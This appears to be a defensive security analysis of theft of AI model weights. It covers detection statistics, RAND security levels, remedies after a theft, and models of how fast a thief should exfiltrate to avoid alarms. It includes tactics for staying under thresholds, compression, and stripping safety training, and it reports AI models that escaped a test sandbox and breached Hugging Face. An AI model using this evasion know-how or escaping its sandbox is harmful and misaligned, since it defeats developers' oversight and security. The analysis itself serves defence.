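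Customers' systems recorded 58% of all simulated attacks but raised alerts for only 14%, so about three in four of the recorded attacks produced no warning. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports that customers blocked about 90% of attempts to spread by one common, conspicuous method, but only about 10% of quieter attempts to explore the network and collect data. A thief looking for model weights would do a lot of exploring and collecting.

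A theft takes many actions, so even an alert rate of 14% per action can make at least one alert likely. If a thief performs ten actions and each has an independent 14% chance of setting off an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 78%. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a company whose rules miss the first action will probably miss similar ones. Even several alerts on the same server were not enough to stop the theft at Target.

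Picus's sample of 338 million simulations is also less informative than its size suggests, because customers can run the same test repeatedly on the same systems and mostly get the same result. The precision of the 7% figure depends more on how many different companies are in the sample. Those companies chose to buy testing software, so they may be more careful about security than most.

### How often a skilled, covert transfer gets caught

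No reliable figure exists for how often DLP or network anomaly detection catches skilled thieves, because nobody knows how often they transfer data out, and the published cases are not a fair sample. In ordinary organisations the rate is probably well under half. Published accounts describe an alert about unusual volumes of data requests at only one of CISA's four organisations, and that alert was late.

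That estimate is weak even for ordinary organisations. Suppose we count the other three tests as failures to notice a transfer. Monitoring that caught 63% of transfers would still miss three in a row about 5% of the time, so the tests alone can't rule out a fairly high catch rate. CISA also designed the tests to cover the whole defence, and in most of them the team didn't need to move much data.

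Why monitoring failed is better established than how often it fails. Equifax's inspection device was not working, Target's staff did not act on their alerts, and the federal agency let most of its machines connect to the outside. None of these thieves had to defeat a well-run system. This is somewhat encouraging for an AI developer, which can renew a certificate, read its alerts and restrict a weight store's connections. But it also means we have very little evidence about how a well-run system performs against a state group that expects monitoring and disguises the transfer.

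## Whether evidence from ordinary companies applies to AI laboratories

None of the victims in these cases and tests was an AI developer, so predicting how an AI laboratory would fare means extrapolating from other organizations. State groups that break into ordinary companies usually stay undetected for months, and those companies' monitoring has rarely caught data on its way out. An attacker can copy out a model's weights in hours or days. If a laboratory's monitoring is no better, a state would probably have the whole file before anyone noticed.

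The weak point in applying evidence from ordinary companies to AI laboratories is the assumption that the two are alike. Their offices are similar, since laboratory staff use much the same laptops, email and accounts as staff at any software company. The servers that run models for customers are different, because the developer can restrict them far more tightly than it can restrict its staff. Research systems are the hardest to judge, because they also hold weights and staff constantly change the systems.

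### One large file

An ordinary company's valuable data is spread across thousands of documents, mailboxes and databases, and most staff need some of it every day. An AI laboratory can identify its most valuable file, the model weights, and few people need to read it directly. RAND expects the large size of the weights to make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

The developer can also plant decoys. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee uses, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alert. Such an alert would almost never be a false alarm. Anthropic (2026) lists fake weights among the safeguards it planned in October 2024. But RAND adds that many experts consider decoys ineffective. An intruder who has found the real weights also has no reason to open a fake copy.

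All this assumes that the developer knows where its weights are. RAND's recommendations for SL2 allow for untracked copies that researchers have made for their own work, and call for storing weights in a small number of central locations only starting at SL3. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said in the talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops.

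A large file size also offers less protection if a thief can use part of the file. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", made of sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens. RAND warns that a portion of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might give a thief dangerous capabilities. At 100 megabits per second, copying a quarter of a 1-terabyte file takes five and a half hours, compared with 22 for the whole file.

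### The people who need access

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a developer could not secure the weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters because an intruder who takes over someone's account gains that person's access. If an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over any given account in a year, independently of the others, the chance of taking over at least one is 18% with 20 accounts, 39% with 50 and over 99% with 500.

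For SL3, RAND would let 20 people make copies of the weights and 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Others could run their own programs on the weights, with a limit on the output. In one of RAND's examples, 50 researchers may each take out 1 gigabyte a month. A thief would need 83 years to collect a terabyte through one of those accounts, or 20 months through all 50.

These rules make research harder. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so it would break the rules. Thiergart argues that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. US security clearances would also take too long for an industry with many foreign staff.

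Requiring a second person's approval is a cheaper safeguard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must give a reason and get a colleague's authorisation for temporary access. An intruder with one stolen account would have to deceive the colleague or find a way around the system. The intruders in the BRICKSTORM cases, who downloaded whole code archives with a single legitimate account, don't seem to have faced anything similar.

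Some thieves are employees, such as a Google engineer, mentioned by Thiergart, who took more than 500 documents about chip design. Most dwell time figures are a poor guide to such cases, because the thief never breaks in. Colleagues may notice warning signs that software misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

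### Model servers and research systems

A server that only runs a model is easier to restrict and check than any system the ordinary companies in the published cases had. This is the best reason to think that their record is too pessimistic for AI laboratories.

Activity on research systems is much less regular. Researchers routinely start new experiments, install software and move terabytes between machines, so a large transfer at an odd hour may be normal. For SL4, RAND wants every communication with the weight store to match one of a small set of well-understood uses, with an alert for anything else. If those uses change every week, staff will either investigate alerts constantly or keep adding exceptions, as the contributors to SigmaHQ did.

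AI agents add to the activity inside a laboratory. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a model that checks a sample of coding agents' work inside the company for misbehaviour. It flags about 10,000 items a week. Software removes common false positives and summarises the rest, and a researcher reviews the summaries and about 20 transcripts. In staged tests the model caught between 91% and 100% of the misbehaviour, so a laboratory may be able to monitor its systems better than an ordinary company can. But the tests were small and involved misbehaving AI rather than human thieves, and Anthropic did not test the false-positive filter.

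### Copies at cloud companies

A laboratory may also keep its weights on several other companies' machines. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires such partners to apply equivalent controls, including audit logs, penetration tests and access approval.

The large cloud companies have more security experience than a young laboratory, so a copy of the weights stored with them may be safer than one on the laboratory's own research machines. But the evidence of an attack is then split between the two companies. The laboratory can monitor requests to its model, but the cloud company runs the equipment underneath, and BRICKSTORM's operators copied password servers from that layer. Evidence was similarly split between several security centres at one organisation, which helped CISA's team go unnoticed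 there.

For SL3, RAND asks for hardware that the developer doesn't share with other organisations. It suspects that no standard cloud service can meet its SL4 requirements for isolating the weights, though a specially built one might.

### Bigger security teams and better attackers

In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger. Its benchmark for SL4 is about 100 people. A company with the same proportion of security staff as Anthropic would reach that number at about 1,900 employees.

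Heavy investment in security doesn't guarantee early detection. F5, RSA and FireEye all sold security products, and state hackers stole from each of them.

A laboratory would probably also face better attackers than most companies. Most intrusions in the industry's data are criminal, and CISA's team entered the federal agency through a flaw that already had a fix. RAND expects capable states to have several unreported flaws available at any time. The espionage cases are a closer match, since the groups behind BRICKSTORM and Salt Typhoon are the kind a laboratory has to plan for. But those groups divided their effort among many victims, whereas a state that badly wanted one model could assign its best team to one laboratory. The published data can't show whether a laboratory's extra defences would outweigh its attackers' greater skill.

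### Known intrusions at AI companies

There appears to be no public case of an intruder stealing a leading laboratory's secret weights over its network. RAND counted two leaks, one of a Meta model in 2023 and one of a Mistral model in January 2024. Both apparently got out through people with legitimate access to copies, so they show little about how well network monitoring works. Competitors who train a model on another model's answers don't obtain its weights, so those cases aren't weight theft.

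In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) says that the hacker took details of AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023, and the hacker apparently had no link to a foreign government. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* reports that the company also told its board, but not law enforcement, because it considered the breach limited.

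The public learned of the OpenAI breach from the New York Times in July 2024, about 15 months after the company's staff did. A laboratory can therefore keep an intrusion quiet for more than a year, so the lack of publicly reported weight thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. The press reports don't give the time it took to detect the breach.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion much sooner. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. Detection therefore took about four days, and disclosure about three more. The intruder, an AI agent system, gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials.

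Hugging Face caught the attack with anomaly detection, using a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. This is encouraging for AI-assisted monitoring, but the agents left more than 17,000 recorded events, and a careful spy would leave far fewer. The agents also spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts were slower before. Four days would have been too long to protect secret weights, because at 100 megabits per second an attacker could copy out even a 4-terabyte file in 3.7 days.

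The company's staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to an open model running on their own equipment. An AI laboratory could avoid this delay by using its own models, if it had already prepared a version that would do the work.

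On 21 July OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a restricted test environment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's statement that its security team discovered the unusual activity. Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees first saw signs of the escape on the weekend of 18–19 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure. Both accounts can be true, but by Reuters' dates OpenAI took nine or ten days to notice.

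The incident shows that a leading laboratory can miss activity even on a system with simple rules about what data may leave. An environment that is supposed to have no open internet access should be one of the easiest places to detect an unexpected connection. No weights were stolen, though, and the models may have sent out far less data than a weight file contains.

### What laboratories claim about state attackers

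Anthropic's 2025 standard is meant to protect weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, nor about ten other groups with comparable resources.

Anthropic's explanation for this has changed. In 2025 it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully help such attackers do harm. By February 2026 it wrote that defending against them would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The second explanation is more worrying because it concerns the strength of the defences rather than the model's usefulness to a state. Anthropic's August statement that no frontier developer could yet keep such attackers out is strong evidence about Anthropic, but weaker evidence about competitors whose defences it can't inspect.

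Anthropic's policy also excludes many insiders from the threats it claims to protect against. Until May 2025 it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revision that month extended this to every insider working for a state, and to everyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Employees with that access are the best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic still has controls, such as the second approval, that make theft by these insiders harder, but it doesn't claim that the controls are enough.

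Thiergart's talk gives an outside estimate that, as of May 2025, most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few working on parts of SL4 and some well below the rest. She based this on her own dealings with the companies and noted that none of it was public. The estimate is informal and a year and a half old, and she leads an effort to get laboratories to adopt stronger security, but it fits Anthropic's account of its own defences. Even a laboratory at SL3 would not reliably stop the standard operations of leading state hackers.

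### Monitoring and response in RAND's recommendations

RAND's recommendations are cumulative, so each level includes everything below it. The table shows the main additions for monitoring and incident response.

| Level | Monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Records of all sensitive interactions with the weights, which nobody can edit; regular searches for stray copies | A funded response team, on call at all hours |
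| SL3 | Automated anomaly detection; staff review of a sample of communications; frequent checks for intruders; decoys | At least one person with direct experience of state-level hackers |
| SL4 | An alert for any communication outside well-understood uses; hardware protection for the logs | At least ten people with such experience, in a team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Frequent, thorough inspection of devices on the isolated network | Security rules stay in force even when the system is down |

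RAND lists specific anomalies to detect at SL3, including jumps in the amount of data sent, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that is not human-readable. These checks suit a model server well because its normal output is readable text, but they would be less useful on a research system that regularly moves weights.

RAND sets no maximum time at any security level for detecting an intruder or cutting off a transfer, though it does suggest times for other tasks. At SL3, staff should install critical security updates on production systems within seven days and search the premises for intruders about once an hour. At SL4, a change to the code that handles the weights should wait at least 24 hours so that several people can review it. RAND also asks for a response team to be on call all night, but a team could do this and still take two days to decide to disconnect a server.

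The missing time limit may matter little at SL4, because RAND also suggests limiting total output to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, copying all the weights would take about 20 years. If the thief could compress a 4-bit model to 1.15 bits per parameter, copying it would still take almost six years, so even detection after 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, would come early enough.

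RAND's output limit at SL3 covers only some of the ways to reach the weights. A laboratory could follow every SL3 recommendation and still go weeks without noticing a theft that takes only a day. If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, many laboratories are at or below about SL3.

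## What detection after the theft can still achieve

Once a thief has a usable copy of the weights, the developer cannot stop it from working. Deleting the developer's own file or training a better model does not affect the stolen copy. The thief can also make another copy within hours for the price of a drive, so seizing one copy would probably leave others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about weights that developers publish on purpose, since nobody can recall all the copies and the developer can't make people install a corrected version.

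The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers on the developer's servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable these. Others, such as a model's refusal to help with a weapon, come from training, and further training can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments that did this. In one, researchers removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, for under $200 of computing. In another, roughly a hundred training examples were enough. The largest models of 2026 have dozens of times as many parameters, so removing their safety training would cost more, but a state could easily afford it.

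Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives a model protection that is harder for a thief to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove some useful abilities. But developers have to do it before they train the model, so they cannot add this protection after detecting a theft.

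A court can order a company to delete a stolen file and fine it for refusing, but the court can't enforce that order in a foreign intelligence service's data centre. An indictment like the one over the Equifax theft doesn't recover the data either.

### Remedies for other kinds of stolen data

Late detection is more useful for most other things that intruders steal.

| Stolen item | What the victim can do afterwards | What the thief still has |
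|---|---|---|
| Password | Change it | Whatever the thief opened before the change |
| Payment card numbers | Have the banks cancel the cards | Any names and addresses stored with them |
| Source code | Fix the flaws it reveals and replace any passwords in it | A readable copy of that version |
| Personal records | Warn people and watch for fraud | Birth dates and medical histories, which nobody can change |
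| Model weights | Protect the next model and prepare for misuse of this one | A working model |

Stolen model weights are in one respect more like stolen medical records than stolen source code, because their usefulness to the thief doesn't depend on anything the victim does later. Unlike with medical records, the harm may fall on people who had no dealings with the victim. After a theft of source code, the victim can still prevent some of the harm. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral AI and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. A spy who finds flaws in stolen code can exploit them only while the victim's customers run the flawed version, and the victim can send those customers a fix.

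### The LLaMA leak

In 2023, Meta tried to remove copies of its LLaMA model from the internet. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that Meta had offered the weights to approved researchers on 24 February, and that about a week later somebody posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

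Meta began sending takedown requests after its LLaMA model leaked, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. One request (Meta, 2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 linked repositories. But CyberScoop had already found the model easily available through several torrents. In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal told Meta in the *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023) that such a model, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". Removing a model from hosting sites doesn't stop determined users with bad intentions, but Meta's requests probably did some good, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such removal a significant barrier to many casual ones.

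Meta knew about the leak because the copies were public, and it knew which websites to contact. A state would keep its copy secret, so the developer might never learn of the theft and would have nobody to send a request to. But a secret copy reaches far fewer people than a public one, which limits misuse by criminals for as long as the state can keep the file secure.

### Protecting the next model

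A late alert can still protect the models the thief has not yet taken. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and an intruder keeps access for 510 days, as an intruder did in the BRICKSTORM case that CISA described. The intruder could take the current model and the next two. If the developer finds and expels the intruder on day 122, it loses only the current model. Protecting later models is probably the most valuable thing late detection can do, and the developer doesn't need anyone else's cooperation to do it.

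But the logs that would show how the intruder got in may have expired, and there may be other routes, as Volexity's client found. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. If the assessments are about right, a state that loses one route could probably find another, so the developer would gain time but not lasting safety.

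### Warnings and penalties

Once warned, other developers can search their own networks for the same intruder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments have access to classified intelligence about attackers that AI companies lack, so an agency might recognise the group from its methods and know which other companies it has attacked. None of this can happen unless the developer reports the theft, and OpenAI didn't tell law enforcement about its 2023 breach.

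Governments have been willing to accuse AI companies in public. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese firms that they said had collected American models' answers on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The developers could log those firms' requests, but proof that a state holds a secret copy of a weight file would be harder to find, and publishing it might expose an informant.

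Penalizing the thief might discourage future thefts. Suppose a stolen model saves a state $200 million in training costs, and the state expects a 20% chance that the victim will discover the theft and identify the thief. The penalty would have to cost the state more than $1 billion for the theft to lose money on average. Late detection helps by raising that 20% chance, since a government can't punish a theft that nobody has found. But a state that wants the model for military reasons may value it at far more than the training cost, and few sanctions would be large enough to deter it. Sanctions should work better against a company that uses the stolen model and needs foreign customers or suppliers.

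### A mark in the weights

A mark hidden in the weights, called a forensic watermark, could help the developer prove where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues tested one that records a time and a place in 128 bits. A time to the nearest second over more than a century takes 32 bits, which leaves 96 to identify the server. The researchers added check bits, which allow a reader to correct errors, and spread the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer of a small model by changing each weight slightly. The developer can read the mark if it knows which weights carry it.

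Making the mark took a tenth of a second on one processor, so a developer could give every server its own mark and change it often. If a copy turned up years later, the mark would show which server to investigate and roughly when the thief copied from it, even if the logs had expired.

The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of its raw bits changed, and the check bits were enough to recover the whole message. This was a mild test. The same paper's compression experiments used about 800 times as many tokens for repair training, and the compression altered the weights much more. Brown and colleagues didn't test deliberate removal, which a state that suspected a mark would surely attempt.

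The developer also needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the mark. If a state runs the model only inside its own agencies, nobody outside has a copy to examine. The mark becomes useful if the state gives the model to a company that publishes it, or if another country's spies obtain a copy.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer for the Mistral leak that RAND counted, VentureBeat reported. He said the leaked copy was watermarked but did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. He suggested that the person who posted the copy might credit Mistral, rather than demanding its removal.

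*Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, argues that detecting copied models and taking legal action is more practical than trying to prevent theft altogether. That makes sense for a company whose competitor sells a copied model in a country with working courts, but it offers little against a state that keeps the model to itself.

### The NSA's stolen hacking tools

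A late warning helped after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. When NSA officials learned of the theft, they told Microsoft about the flaw, according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the attack code a month later, and about a month after that, criminals used it to spread ransomware called WannaCry.

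Microsoft's fix came too late to recover the tool, but it protected everyone who had installed the fix. WannaCry still locked more than 200,000 computers (Fortune, 2017). Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* attributed the spread partly to the many computers that still lacked the fix two months after its release. NSA officials had also failed to tell the public how serious the flaw was. The damage could have been much greater, and Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit Long Before It Was Leaked* (2017) raises the question of what would have happened if the group had published the tool before Microsoft had a fix.

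The NSA knew which flaw its tool exploited, and one company could fix it. A stolen model might find thousands of flaws in many companies' software, and the developer wouldn't know which ones the thief had found. But the developer still has its own copy of the model, so it can search widely used software for the same flaws and report them. Anthropic took a similar precaution, though no theft had occurred, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was soon investigating a claim that outsiders had gained access through a supplier. Anthropic can cut off that kind of access because the model runs on servers it can control, which isn't true of stolen weights.

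Such preparation takes time, and the thief has a head start equal to the delay in detection. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some harm may be impossible to prevent by the time the theft is detected. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened current encryption, and eight technology companies urged organisations to change to newer methods. Faisal adds that, according to the NSA, adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. New encryption can't protect data they have already collected.

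### Denying the thief chips

A thief needs processors to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if models come to rely on much more computation per answer, running a stolen model as widely as its developer does would cost far more than training it did. A government that restricts chip exports could therefore limit how much a thief gets from the model.

Limiting a state's access to chips probably couldn't prevent a few important uses of a stolen model. If each processor can hold 150 gigabytes, a 1.5-terabyte model fits on ten, and any state able to steal the weights can find ten processors. Hacking doesn't have to take much computing, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardest simulated network cost about $50. Limits would do more against a state that wanted to run millions of copies for research or to serve a whole economy. Late detection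 adds only a little to them, because a government can restrict chips whether or not it knows of a theft.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

Some stolen models may be worth little by the time anyone notices the theft, because better ones have appeared. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's, falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, after *t* years a copy saves the thief only 1/4^*t* of the original training cost.

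The lag of open models behind closed ones gives a stricter measure, because nobody needs to steal a model if they can download one that is just as capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put that lag at under a year and shrinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, published in August, puts it at only several months. New open models come out often. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Mistral each released one with at least a trillion parameters between July and October 2026.

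The table assumes that a theft begins on the day the developer finishes a model. It shows how much of the model's value remains when the thief finishes copying it, if an equally good open model appears after six months or after a year.

| Time to complete the copy | Share of training cost saved | Lead over open models, 6-month lag | Lead over open models, 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 96% | 172 days | 355 days |
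| 122 days | 63% | 60 days | 243 days |
| 200 days | 47% | none | 165 days |
| 393 days | 22% | none | none |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* similarly suggests that if a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has it. The paper's checks would make the theft take 200 days, which is long enough if the lag is six months but not if it is a year.

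A slow theft is close to harmless if, by the time the copy is complete, an open model can do everything the stolen one can. A better model that only the developer has doesn't reduce the harm, because the thief can't download it. The open model also has to match the stolen one on dangerous tasks, which equal scores on general tests don't establish. Its makers may have removed dangerous material from its training data, while the stolen model's developer relied on server filters that aren't part of the stolen copy. The stolen model could then remain more useful for making a weapon for years.

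An outdated copy may also help an attacker find weaknesses in similar models that are still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this possibility for open models, and a stolen predecessor would probably resemble the developer's current model more closely than an open one does. A stolen model would also keep its value longer if progress slowed. The argument doesn't apply to a fast theft, since a thief who copies the weights in a day has nearly the whole lead left, even if the developer finds out months later.

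### Incomplete copies

If an alert interrupts the transfer, the thief has only part of the file. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. This is usually reasonable, because a language model passes each token through its layers in order. A model missing a fifth of its layers would probably produce poor text or nonsense until someone repaired it with more training. The assumption is weaker for a mixture-of-experts model, because RAND warned that a stolen portion of perhaps a quarter might be dangerous.

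Parts of a model can also have some use in another model. The single layer that Brown and colleagues recovered worked inside a weaker model after only tens of training steps. But they had much more trouble recovering a whole model, even with every layer available, so their result is weak evidence that a thief could do much with half a file.

Investigators can't use the volume of stolen data alone to tell how much of a model was taken, because the thief may have compressed it. A 1-terabyte model compressed 14-fold takes up about 70 gigabytes. If 70 gigabytes left the network, the thief might have 7% of the original file or a rough copy of the whole model. Unless the developer knows what the intruder sent, it should assume the thief has a copy of the whole model.

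An intruder who has stolen part of the weights file may come back for the rest. The developer can prevent this by deleting every copy of that version of the weights that the intruder might reach, including backups, or by moving the copies to drives with no network connection. If customers still use the model, the developer has to choose between interrupting the service and leaving the rest of the file within the intruder's reach.

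## How fast detection and response must be

A developer can undo little of a theft once the weights have been copied, so it needs to know how likely an alert is to come before the copy is complete. Dwell times give a rough estimate, and they suggest that ordinary monitoring would fail to detect nearly every one-day transfer before it finished.

### From dwell time to the odds of detection

Suppose defenders have the same chance of noticing an intruder on every day of an intrusion. If the median dwell time is *m* days, half of all intruders are still undetected after *m* days, and the chance of detection within *T* days is

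1 − 0.5^(*T*/*m*).

The median of 122 days that Kutscher reports for espionage then means a chance of detection of about 0.57% a day. The table applies the same calculation to the median for all intrusions. For the BRICKSTORM cases only an average is available, so the daily chance is roughly one divided by that average. The last row uses the 0.1% a day that Brown and colleagues assumed when they estimated how often a theft would succeed.

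| Basis | Chance of detecting a one-day transfer | Chance of detecting a ten-day transfer | Days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions, median 14 days | 4.8% | 39% | 60 |
| Espionage, median 122 days | 0.57% | 5.5% | 527 |
| BRICKSTORM, average 393 days | 0.25% | 2.5% | 1,177 |
| Brown and colleagues' assumption | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,994 |

Brown and colleagues call their figure highly situational and assume that attackers would limit their activity enough to keep it low. The figure implies a median dwell time of almost two years, much longer than Mandiant's median for espionage.

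The assumed daily chance of detection matters much more for slow thefts than for fast ones. The 188-day theft, in which a compressed model is hidden in text answers, would succeed 83% of the time if the daily chance of detection were 0.1%, 34% of the time at 0.57%, and about once in 11,000 attempts at 4.8%. A one-day transfer would succeed more than 95% of the time at any of these rates.

### Why the daily chance isn't constant

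Intrusions can't all have the same constant daily chance of being detected. A 14-day median would make that chance 4.8%, and only about one intrusion in 8,000 would last six months, yet Mandiant describes groups that stay for more than a year. The overall median mixes intruders whom defenders find within days with intruders they rarely find, and a state group is probably in the second category. The espionage median may also mix well-monitored and badly monitored victims.

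A bigger problem for weight theft is that copying the weights is probably the most conspicuous stage, so detection is likelier on the day of the transfer than on an average day. The odds in the table may therefore be far too low for a developer that monitors outgoing traffic well.

Sophos found a median of 1.87 hours between data leaving and detection, compared with 2.7 hours in the previous edition (Sophos 2025). If half of all thefts were detected within 1.87 hours, the chance of detection would be 31% an hour, more than a thousand times the espionage rate. But many of these thieves were detected because they used ransomware, which a state that wants the weights wouldn't use. The true chance of detecting a weight transfer lies somewhere between these two rates and depends on how fast the thief sends the data.

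### Whether a thief should hurry

A simple formula can represent the effect of speed. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured its values for a real AI developer. Let the rate of detection be

*a* + *b* × *r*^*k*,

where *r* is the rate at which the thief sends data. The constant *a* covers the risk of simply being in the network, and *b* × *r*^*k* is the extra risk from the transfer. Sending a file of size *S* takes *S*/*r* days, so the expected number of alerts during the transfer is

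*A* = (*S*/*r*) × (*a* + *b* × *r*^*k*),

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*A*).

If *k* is 1, the formula becomes *A* = *aS*/*r* + *bS*. Doubling the speed doubles the extra risk per hour but halves the number of hours, so the transfer itself adds *bS* at any speed. The background risk, *aS*/*r*, shrinks as the speed rises, so the thief does best by going as fast as possible.

If *k* is 2, then *A* = *S* × (*a*/*r* + *br*). A higher rate shortens the thief's time in the network but attracts more attention. The best rate for the thief is *r* = √(*a*/*b*), where the two risks are equal.

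The next table assumes a 1-terabyte file and sets *a* to the espionage rate of 0.0057 a day. It sets *b* so that sending a terabyte a day adds a hundred times the background risk. The last column assumes the developer needs 12 hours to respond, so it counts only alerts that come at least 12 hours before the transfer ends.

| Rate | Length of transfer | Chance of an alert, *k* = 1 | Chance of an alert, *k* = 2 | Chance of an alert in time, *k* = 2 |
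|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 68% | 44% | 44% |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | 47% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 TB a day | 1 day | 44% | 44% | 25% |
| 10 TB a day | 2.4 hours | 43% | 99.7% | 0% |

With *k* = 2, a thief who wants to stay unnoticed would send 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who only wants the file would send 10 terabytes a day and accept almost certain detection, because the transfer would finish in 2.4 hours, before the developer could respond. Sensitive monitoring therefore deters fast theft only if the response is faster than the transfer.

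The realistic value of *k* depends on the kind of monitoring. If a developer checks a random sample of outgoing messages, every message with hidden data is equally likely to be checked, so the risk grows in proportion to the amount sent, as with *k* = 1. Monitoring that adds up traffic over time is closer to *k* = 2. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) describes a "square-root law", under which the amount of data that someone can hide in a noisy channel grows with the square root of the time available. Hiding twice as much data at the same total risk therefore takes four times as long. The data is then sent at half the rate with a quarter of the risk per day, so the risk per day grows with the square of the rate.

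The square-root law on its own would favour a thief with unlimited patience, but the background risk *a* makes waiting dangerous. A developer can raise *a* without examining the transfer, by searching its network for intruders more often.

An alarm with a fixed threshold works differently again, because the risk of detection rises steeply near the threshold. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) models a thief who chooses a route and a duration, and a defender who chooses how far traffic on each link may exceed its average. When Caulfield increased the amount of data, the thief's best duration rose from 40–50 periods to 280–350, which kept the speed roughly constant. In the basic version, the thief got away with an average of only 1.1 of the 20 units of data.

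That result is too optimistic for most real networks, because the model assumes that any alert on the thief's route ends the theft at once. Caulfield notes that staff may mistake a real alert for a false one, or investigate and find nothing. In the model, the thief also gains from every unit stolen, whereas someone stealing weights gets little from a small part of the file.

A thief who knows the threshold can stay just below it, so a defender may do better to vary it. The 2019 review *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* describes a model by Durkota and colleagues in which randomly varying the threshold reduced the amount of data stolen by 30% compared with the best fixed threshold. This takes little effort to try, though the 30% comes from a model, not a working network.

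### The time budget

If the transfer causes the first alert, the time available depends on how long the copying takes. Let *D* be the delay between the start of the transfer and the first alert, and *R* the response time. The thief needs a fraction *f* of a file of size *S*, compresses it by a factor *z*, and sends it at rate *r*. The developer stops the theft only if

*D* + *R* ≤ *f* × *S* / (*z* × *r*).

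For a 2-terabyte file, the right-hand side gives these budgets:

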